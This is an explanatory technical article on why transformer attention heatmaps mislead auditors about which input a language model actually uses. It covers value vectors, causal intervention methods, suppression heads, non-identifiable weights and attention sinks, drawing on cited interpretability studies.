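# Why attention weights mislead about what information a language model uses

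## What attention weights are and what auditors infer from them

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, computes as it processes text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words, word pieces or punctuation marks. For each token, the network combines information from earlier tokens, and the weights, each between 0 and 1, set each earlier token's share in that combination. Researchers often draw these weights as a heatmap and treat the bright cells as a record of what the model relied on. Auditors, meaning anyone who checks how a model reached its answers, can be tempted to do the same.

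In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (June 2026), Zhong, Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The model writes a reasoning trace (intermediate text) before it answers. In one story about two people, Matthew and Grant, it has to classify Matthew's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. Two facts determine the answer: Matthew loves bananas and wants them within reach, and the banana ends up further away from him. In an attention heatmap of the model's last layer, bright bands appeared on exactly the two sentences that state these facts.

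The team then checked 100 examples from two datasets. Three PhD students independently marked the smallest set of sentences that determines the right answer, and the team kept the sentences that at least two students had marked. It then ranked each story's sentences by the average attention they received in the last layer while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. In 89% of cases, the top three sentences included all the marked ones, or three of them where the students had marked more.

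This result shows that the model's attention and human readers tend to pick out the same sentences. It doesn't show that the model used those sentences to reach its answer, because the attention test involved no intervention, such as blocking attention to a top-ranked sentence to see whether the answer changed. The study also doesn't report a chance rate. In a ten-sentence story with two marked sentences, three random picks would include both about 7% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a simple rule such as "pick the last three sentences" might do much better than random picks in stories where the twist comes late.

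Zhong and colleagues ran a separate causal test in which they rewrote decisive words, such as changing "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer flipped. Accuracy on one dataset fell by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 17.1 points for a version of the model trained on correct answers alone. This is decent evidence that the answers depend on the decisive facts. However, a rewrite changes the story, and the result would be the same whether the facts reached the answer through last-layer attention or by another route.

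### How an attention head works

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position on its own. Each position has a running vector that starts as the token's vector, and both parts of every layer add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

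Attention is the only part of the network that can carry information from earlier words to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. This is the best reason to look at attention weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a "side benefit" and included examples of attention patterns that seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences.

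Within a layer, attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The queries and keys set the weights. For position i reading from position j, the attention weight is

aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors (64 in the original transformer). The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that a head's weights sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In models that generate text, position i can only read from itself and from earlier positions.

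The value vectors hold the content. The head adds them up in proportion to the weights:

rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

It then multiplies rᵢ by a fourth learned matrix, the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

A heatmap shows only aᵢⱼ from this calculation. The values and the output projection determine what information the head moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that this is completely separable from the choice of which positions to read. The softmax also forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still assign weight to some token. Often this is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the weight regardless of its relevance.

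### From one head to an attention map

An attention map for one head is a table with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it reads from. Even the small encoder in the 2017 paper, with six layers of eight heads, produced 48 maps for every sentence, so analysts tend to average them.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, reproduced the usual workflow. They extracted attention maps from every layer and head, averaged them over heads, layers or both, drew heatmaps and arc diagrams, and compared the strongest links with the relations a linguist would expect. The theory-of-mind study used a similar method, averaging over all heads in the last layer and pooling the tokens into sentences.

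Averaging attention weights across heads hides differences between them. If one head gives a sentence a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both heads had given it 0.5, although the model is doing different things in the two cases. The average also counts every head equally, including heads that add almost nothing to the output. A heatmap of only the last layer also doesn't show what information reached a position in earlier layers, of which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 27.

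The column labels can also mislead. At the bottom of the network, a column labelled "bananas" stands for the word "bananas", but higher up, the vector at that position also contains information from other positions. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers, a token's vector was substantially less similar to its original embedding. They also found that the maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores. They give no figures for either finding, so it's hard to know how large the effects were. Still, if maps look sensible even after the input is scrambled, a sensible-looking map is weak evidence about what the model is doing.

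### Two claims that auditors make

The standard assumption, as Abdelhalim and colleagues put it, is that if a model gives high attention from one token to another, the second token has a meaningful influence on the representation or prediction at the first. In an audit, this tends to come with a companion assumption about low attention. It helps to write them down as separate claims:

- **The high-weight claim:** if a token has a high attention weight, the model used it.
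- **The low-weight claim:** if a token has a low attention weight, the model did not use it.

Auditors may infer that a model used the parts of its input with high attention weights, or that it ignored the parts with low weights. Either inference could be right while the other is wrong. A hospital checking whether a model took a patient's allergy list into account needs the first, while a regulator checking whether a lending model ignored an applicant's postcode needs the second. The regulator's mistake is arguably more dangerous because it clears a model that deserved a closer look.

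Current research uses attention weights both to detect errors and to trace how information reaches an answer. *CodeTD* (2026), which describes a method for detecting hallucinated computer code, interprets each weight as an "interaction force" between two tokens. In its illustration, correct code has strong links back to the prompt and hallucinated code has weak ones. *Saliency-R1* (2026), on models that reason about images, multiplies the weights between image and reasoning trace by the weights between reasoning trace and answer to quantify how visual information reaches the answer. An error detector can work if the weights correlate with errors for any reason, but a measure of how information travels works only if the weights track the route it actually took.

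Even when an auditor correctly infers from a high attention weight that the model used a token, that may not explain much. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally", and attention to the earlier "Sally" did carry the name forward. The researchers call this "not a useful explanation" because it doesn't show why the heads attended to that token over all the others.

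### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A heatmap that highlights "Matthew loves bananas" is plausible because most readers would highlight the same words, but it is faithful only to the extent that those words drove the model's output.

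Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. If people could tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human-made labels have the same weakness because they encode what the model should have done, while a good method must also explain the model's wrong answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for plausibility. By that standard, the 89% in the theory-of-mind study is a plausibility score.

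An explanation's usefulness doesn't establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the heatmaps that highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases like a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

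The two properties can also conflict in practice. Sun compared three kinds of highlights and found that highlighting pairs of related text spans did best on most measures. But those highlights showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness based on whether the model's confidence in its answer falls when the highlighted text is removed.

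Attention maps may still be useful, and researchers have argued since 2019 over whether they count as explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is unproductive, because any explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. They treat a heatmap as a set of claims about relevance, which researchers can test by erasing parts of the input. If erasing the highest-ranked tokens leaves the decision unchanged, or erasing the lowest-ranked tokens changes it, that is evidence against the heatmap's ranking.

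### Measuring influence

Saying that a model "used" a token requires a definition of use that doesn't depend on attention. The natural choice is influence, which is the change in the output when someone intervenes on the token or on an internal component of the model. If f(x) is the logit of a particular answer for the text x, then the influence of a sentence in x is f(x) minus the same logit after the intervention. Deleting the sentence, blanking it out and replacing it with a different one can all give different values.

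**Ablation** removes or blanks a token or component. For example, an auditor could delete the sentence about Matthew's love of bananas and run the model again. If the logit for "negative" falls from 6 to 2, the sentence had an influence of 4 on that logit. The main drawback, as Sun notes, is that the shortened text may be unlike normal input or may lack useful context, and these problems may cause some of the change.

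**Gradient attribution** measures how fast the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. If a small change to the vector for "loves" moves the logit for "negative" ten times as much as an equal change to the vector for "Grant", then "loves" gets ten times the score. The method takes little compute because one backward pass gives scores for all the tokens. However, it only describes small changes, so it can miss a dependence that shows up when you remove the word.

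**Activation patching** replaces an internal vector with the one from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the Paris behaviour in the new context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

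*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Patching from a clean run into a corrupted one tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching from a corrupted run into a clean one tests what is necessary to maintain it. The results can differ when a model stores the same fact in two places, because either copy might be enough to restore the behaviour, while corrupting just one breaks nothing.

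### Direct and indirect effects

An intervention measures the total effect of a change, which may reach the output by several routes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that patching an attention head may change the logits directly or by altering a later component. A refinement called path patching lets the change reach only chosen components, so researchers can measure one route at a time.

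The same distinction matters most for attention maps when it is applied to positions in the text. A word has a direct effect when a head at the answer position reads from the word's position. It has an indirect effect when its information first moves to another position. In the banana story, a head in an early layer might copy information from "bananas" to a later word such as "moved", and a head in a later layer might then read from "moved" at the answer position. Deleting "bananas" from the story would capture both kinds of effect, but a single attention weight describes only one step of one route. So deleting "bananas" could change the answer even if the weight from the answer position to that word were close to zero in every layer.

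## Why a large weight can contribute little to the output

An attention head can give most of its weight to a token that adds almost nothing to the head's output, because the token's contribution also depends on the length and direction of its value vector. Later layers can then amplify that output, cancel it or leave it unused.

### A worked example

Suppose a head at the answer position reads three earlier tokens, A, B and C, with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Each token contributes to the residual stream its weight times its transformed value vector, which is its value vector multiplied by the output projection. If the transformed value vectors have lengths, or norms, of 0.1, 2 and 4, the contributions have norms of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.20. A heatmap of the weights would make A look about five times as important as B, even though B's contribution to the head's output is almost four times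 the size of A's.

Length measures how much the head writes, but not whether it favours the answer. Each possible answer corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and moving along that direction raises the answer's logit. The cosine between a contribution and this direction is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. If the cosines are 0, +0.9 and −1, multiplying each by the size of the contribution gives the effect on the answer:

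| Token | Weight | Value norm | Size of contribution | Cosine with answer | Effect on answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | +0.9 | +0.27 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | −1 | −0.20 |

Token A has 80% of the weight but contributes nothing to the answer, while token C, with 5%, opposes the answer almost as strongly as B supports it. The head's net push toward the answer is only +0.07, and it would rise to +0.27 if a researcher zeroed C's value vector. Anyone who judged the tokens' importance by their weights would therefore overrate A and underrate C.

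These are only direct effects, so an effect of 0 at this head doesn't prove that A was irrelevant. A later layer could still use A's contribution.

### Weighting attention by the size of the value vector

The example is extreme, because C's value vector is 40 times as long as A's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much these lengths vary in practice. They proposed replacing the attention weight with the norm of the weighted vector:

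‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j as it enters the attention layer, and f(xⱼ) is its transformed value vector. The contributions column in the worked example shows this measure.

The team ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and recorded the weights and norms in all 144 heads. Within a head, the norms typically varied by about 22% around their average. But in the head with the widest spread, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, so two tokens with equal weights could make very unequal contributions.

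The differences were also systematic. The separator markers between passages in BERT's input received large weights but had short value vectors, as sinks often do. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. It was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter value vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its norm and 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of words such as "the" mainly through their value vectors, which an attention map leaves out.

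A second experiment used a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, the researchers picked the German word with either the highest weight or the highest norm, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, using norms instead of weights cut the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0. This was better than one dedicated alignment tool (28.4) but worse than another (21.0). However, human alignments show which words ought to correspond, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction the experiment tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

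More recent work finds the same mismatch between weights and values in larger models. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) examines which stored tokens a model can discard to save memory. It found that some tokens in Mistral-7B have large transformed values but small attention weights. A rule based on weights alone would probably discard these tokens.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives causal evidence from a study of how a model assembles a word from its pieces. Patching the outputs of three heads in an early layer closed 39% of the gap between the two runs being compared. Almost all of this effect came from the value vectors at a single position, while patching the attention patterns changed almost nothing. The two runs' heatmaps could therefore be nearly interchangeable here even though the heads were moving different information.

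### Adding direction

A norm is never negative, so norm-weighted attention would still give C a healthy score of 0.20 in the worked example. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the missing direction. Their score for token j at position i is

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, f(xⱼ))

where oᵢ is the output of the head or of the whole attention layer. The scores add up to 1, like attention weights, but a token that pulls against the output gets a negative score.

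In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of a text received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution. Among the other tokens, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution. Multiplying the weight by the norm raised this to 58%, while multiplying the weight by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. Direction therefore explained more of the remaining variation than length did. The three factors together explain 100% of the variation by definition, so these percentages don't validate the measure.

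A removal experiment provides better evidence. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Contribution weights best predicted which tokens the model needed and which it could do without, and raw attention was the worst predictor. The researchers protected sinks from removal in the main test because removing them damages a model so badly that it would have hidden the differences between measures. The advantage of contribution weights was smaller when the researchers ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer.

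Contribution weights still don't measure support for a particular answer. Suppose that in the worked example A's vector is perpendicular to both of the others. The contribution weights are then 0.23 for A, 1.27 for B and −0.49 for C. A gets a positive score because it accounts for part of the head's output, even though that part has no direct effect on the answer. If a head's whole output opposed the answer, the tokens with positive scores could be the ones that oppose it most. To measure support for one answer, an auditor has to project the tokens' vectors onto that answer's direction, as in the table, or intervene.

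### Tokens that count against the answer

Some heads make a word less likely by attending strongly to it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied prompts in which one name appears twice and the right answer is the other name, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The study replaced each head's output with its average and recorded how far the model's preference for the right name fell. In three models, the heads that caused the largest drop gave average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 from the final position to the second mention of the repeated name. These heads helped the model by lowering that name's score. A heatmap of the first head would be bright on "John", and a reader could easily conclude that the model favoured "John".

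In a sense it is still true here that a high weight means the model used the token. But people usually read bright tokens in a heatmap as support for the answer, and this token counts against it.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of a token the model is already predicting. If a researcher removes the first head, the token stays highly predicted, so the second head, in a later layer, suppresses it more. The final output may barely change, even though the first head normally suppresses the token. Ablating a single head can therefore understate its role.

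Suppression also occurs when a model processes a negated question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) restored the outputs of selected heads in Gemma 3 12B to their values without the negation. For one head, restoring only what it read from the answer tokens made the original answer about 14% more likely, so the head had been using those tokens to suppress that answer. Restoring the full outputs of five such heads shifted the normalised gap between the original and alternative answers by 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads.

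*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found, however, that attention in these cases more often promotes a representation of the negated meaning than suppresses the un-negated answer. The tokens that the middle attention layers pushed down included words related to the un-negated answer in just over 30% of examples.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the most attended token counts against a prediction, using nine datasets. The test removes the part of the input with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction moves in the direction that the score implies. Attention weights are always positive, so confidence should fall, and the explanation fails the test if confidence rises instead. The researchers removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, masking them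 and setting their attention to zero) and averaged the results.

They also multiplied attention by its gradient, which measures how the prediction responds to a small change in the weight, and tried using only the gradient's size or only its sign. The failure rates on Yelp reviews, AG News articles and questions about images were:

| Score | Yelp | AG News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
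| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attention is misleading because it can't show a negative effect. In one Yelp review that a model classed as negative, both "good service" and "horrible garbage" got positive attention scores. Norm-weighted attention has the same limitation, and it and raw attention did worst overall in the test.

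The sign is probably only part of the problem. Any rise in confidence, however small, counts as a failure in this test, so a token with no effect would fail about half the time through noise. Multiplying by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive, yet it cut failures on AG News from 28% to 7%. This suggests that many failures came from tokens that did very little, like A in the worked example, rather than from tokens that strongly lowered confidence, like C. The text models were small classifiers built on older types of network, so these rates may not apply to current language models.

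### Different weights, same output

A more theoretical objection is that different attention weights can produce the same head output. Suppose a head reads three tokens, X, Y and Z, and Y's value vector is exactly halfway between the other two. Weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 then produce the same output as weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Y would look nearly irrelevant in a heatmap of the first set and decisive in a heatmap of the second, even though everything downstream of the head is identical.

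Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives exist whenever a text is long enough. The argument has three steps:

1. If value vectors have 64 numbers each, as in BERT, at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. In a text of n tokens, there are therefore at least n − 64 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the head's output.
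2. The new weights must also sum to 1. This adds one more constraint and leaves at least n − 65 ways.
3. No weight may fall below zero. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so a sufficiently small shift always leaves every weight positive.

For a document of 1,000 tokens, this gives at least 935 independent directions in which the weights could move. But the proof doesn't establish how far they can move. If many weights are close to zero, as they often are in long texts, some of the alternative sets of weights may be almost the same as the original.

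Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out a gap in the argument. A head can't produce every possible table of weights, because it has to compute them from its queries and keys. If each key has 64 numbers, the table of scores before the softmax can have a rank of at most 64, which limits the patterns it can contain. For each of a set of film reviews, the team built 1,000 alternative weight tables, all of which required a higher rank than the head could reach. The weights are therefore less arbitrary than the original proof implies, but the team concluded that they still aren't guaranteed to be unique.

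The model did compute one particular set of weights, and the alternatives are hypothetical, so a heatmap can still be accurate as a record of the weights. But an auditor shouldn't conclude from it that the model gave its answer because Y had a weight of 0.90, because the answer in the example above would have been the same with a weight of 0.10.

Brunner and colleagues proposed a partial fix called effective attention, which subtracts the component of the weights that the value vectors cancel out. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested it on five language tasks. Much of the weight on separator markers and punctuation disappeared, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more. The marker at the start of the text kept its weight,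 although Kobayashi's team had found that its contribution was small. The two methods can disagree because effective attention removes only what cancels exactly and does not adjust for short vectors.

Effective attention can also include negative weights, so its weights can't be read as shares. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) consider this a serious flaw and propose "efficient attention" instead. It subtracts only shifts that change neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights. The efficient weights therefore still sum to 1, and all weight patterns that give the same output reduce to the same efficient version. Brunner's team had already considered a version of this idea and thought it was unclear how to interpret the resulting weights.

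Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a proper probability distribution. The X, Y and Z example is a counterexample, since raw weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give efficient weights of roughly 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. The proof works by induction, removing one token at a time, but the remaining weights need not sum to 1, so the assumption for the smaller case doesn't apply.

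The experiments don't support the claim that efficient attention explains predictions. They used small classifiers with a single attention layer. Raw and efficient attention gave almost identical predictions, but they had to, because the method preserves the head's output. The efficient weights were also close to uniform, so it is hard to tell from them which words mattered.

Even if the weights are unique, a token with a large weight can have no effect on the output. In the first worked example, if A's value vector is again perpendicular to the other two, no value vector is a combination of the others. Both methods therefore leave token A's weight at 0.80, although its effect is zero.

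## Attention sinks and why models attend to irrelevant tokens

Attention sinks are tokens that, like A in the first worked example, receive most of the weight but have almost no effect. They are common in large language models and take up much of a typical attention map. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran 170 prompts through Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,128 heads. In 78% of those heads, the first token received more than 0.8 of the weight on average. It therefore received at least 62% of all attention, and the researchers put its share at almost 80%. The first token is usually a start marker that is identical in every prompt, so it carries no information about the text.

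### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight of 0. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes and the text has 1,000 tokens but no apostrophe. If every token scores 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream.

A sink avoids this. If the first token scores 10 and the others still score 0, the first token's weight is

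e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) ≈ 0.96

When a head that attends to apostrophes finds none, it puts most of its weight on the sink token. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. When an apostrophe appears and scores 14, it takes 0.98 of the weight and the sink's share falls to 0.02. The sink's score therefore works like a threshold that a real match has to beat.

Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The start marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. The team calls the head's default state an approximate "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

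To act as a sink, the first token must also get a high score from nearly every position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examines how this happens in LLaMA3-8B. After the first few layers, the residual stream vector at the first position is far longer than the vectors elsewhere, because a few of its numbers, called massive activations, are enormous. The model rescales every vector before computing queries, keys and values, and the first token's keys and values come out shorter than average. Its key still gets high scores because it points in a similar direction to most queries, and its short value vector keeps the head's output small.

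### From BERT's separator to the first token

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues described this pattern in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), before it was called an attention sink. They found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator marker, and that heads with a specific function attended to it when that function didn't apply. They also computed the gradient of BERT's error with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention became very small. Attending slightly more or less to the separator therefore made almost no difference to the output, which supports the no-op explanation and fits the short value vectors that Kobayashi's team later measured. This test covered only small changes in attention, not what would happen if the separator were missing altogether.

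*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in work on very long texts. A model can save memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens, but its predictions deteriorate badly unless it also keeps those of the first few. The researchers trained two models with 160 million parameters, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. Both learned at a similar rate, but the standard model needed several initial tokens to stay stable on long texts, while the other needed only its sink token. This suggests that attention heads need a fixed place to put their weight, whatever the opening words are.

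Attention sinks also appear when the text is meaningless. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention weight on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text and 91% on random sequences of tokens. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 97% and 75%. When the input was a single repeated token, the share fell to 0% in both models. The vectors at all positions are then identical, so they all have massive activations and the weight spreads out among them.

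### When sinks form and what they are for

Gu and colleagues also trained small models of about 60 million parameters to see what produces sinks. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, and they disappeared when the team cut the training data sharply. Training also affected where the sink formed. When the team always put the same token in the second or third position during training, that token became the sink.

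Two of their experiments are especially relevant to heatmaps. In one, the researchers gave every head an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. The sink moved into that slot in 73% of heads and left the first token completely, while the model's prediction error stayed about the same (3.72, versus 3.73 for the standard model). Many heads in this model were therefore giving a large share of their weight to a slot that can't add anything to the output.

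In the other experiment, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each weight independently, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but forced the weights to sum to 1, the share rose to 30%. The requirement to sum to 1 therefore seems to be the main cause, and the exact shape of the softmax matters much less. In a model with 1 billion parameters, dropping the requirement cut the share from 45% to 2.5% and raised the prediction error slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

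Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent "over-mixing". Every attention layer blends vectors from different positions. After many layers and over a long text, the vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. A head that puts its weight on a sink does very little blending. To test this, the team changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured the effect on the vectors at other positions. The effect was much larger without the start marker.

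If this theory is right, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and so should larger models. The evidence on length is good. The team trained 120-million-parameter models on the same amount of data but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, while the models' prediction errors were similar. The evidence on size is weaker. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B, but that is only three models. Gu and colleagues compared five families and found a clear trend with size in only one, although almost every head already meets their lower threshold, which leaves little room for a trend.

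### A task that requires a sink

These experiments don't show whether a softmax model could learn to do without sinks. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that it can't for at least one task. Each input is a fixed start marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is flagged as a trigger. At the trigger's position, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start marker, and everywhere else it must output zero.

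According to the theorem, a softmax model with one attention layer must have an almost perfect sink if it does the task almost perfectly. More precisely, for any sequence length of at least four and any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every such model with worst-case error below η gives the start marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

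The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head gives noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. Its output can stay near zero only if the value matrix shrinks those tokens to almost nothing. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger's position, where it has to output their average, and it can't recover information the matrix has removed.

The theorem covers models made only of attention layers, with a single head in each and no residual stream. It also assumes random content and near-zero error. The guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers, where it implies only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some non-trigger position. When Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers and four heads per layer on the task, one head put almost no weight on the start marker while others had strong sinks. So the theorem doesn't prove that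 the sinks in Llama are necessary, let alone 78% of them. It does show that sinks aren't necessarily a flaw in training. A version of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the same task exactly, with no weight on the start marker.

### What makes the first token special

Other work from 2026 traces how particular models build their sinks. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. They found three parts that work together:

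1. The multilayer perceptron in the first layer turns the position vector for position 1 into a vector with three massive activations.
2. The key matrix converts those three numbers into a key that points in a particular direction.
3. Every query includes a fixed vector, the query bias, that points the same way, so position 1 gets a high score whatever token is reading.

The team then changed one part at a time and measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position:

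| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's own vector | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random numbers | 0.563 |

Zeroing the first token's own vector made almost no difference, but changing its position vector nearly eliminated the sink. A bright first column in a GPT-2 attention heatmap therefore reflects the token's position and has almost nothing to do with its identity.

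Llama models have no learned position vectors, so their sinks must arise differently. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace them to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its attention output is a single value vector, whereas the outputs at later positions are averages of several and so vary less. In Llama-2-7B, a few neurons in an early layer respond strongly to the unaveraged vector and write a huge number into one coordinate of the residual stream. After rescaling, that coordinate is about 263 times the average size. The first token's key is therefore almost the same whatever the token is.

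The team tested this by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier position, and it became a sink. Exaggerating how far that token's attention output differed from the average also made it a sink, but multiplying the output itself by the same factor did not. This is good causal evidence for Llama-2, and the results were similar in Llama-3-8B. But this mechanism can't fully explain the sink in GPT-2, which nearly vanished when the first token's position vector was swapped, even though that token still attended only to itself. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks arise from different components in different models, because each of the three components they identified is missing from some model that still has sinks. An auditor therefore can't rule out sinks in a new model just because it lacks a known component.

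Massive activations usually appear before the sink, but this order may not always hold. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, compared 50 prompts in Qwen3. By a strict criterion, the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in all of them, after the sink had formed at layer 3 in ten prompts and before it formed at layer 7 in the other forty. Yang and Song found a more general change in how the residual stream vectors were spread out, which was clearest two to three layers before a sink formed. Editing this spread changed later sinks only slightly, weakening them in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthening them in GPT-OSS.

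### Sinks that add something

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that two kinds of sink can produce the same bright column in an attention map, so you can't tell them apart from the attention weights alone. In a **no-op sink**, like most of those described so far, the value vector is close to zero, so the head writes almost nothing. In a **broadcast sink**, the value vector is of normal size, so the head adds roughly the same vector to every position that attends to the sink.

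The team studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens. In a large pretrained model, the sinks fell into two groups. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and nearly the same effect at every position.

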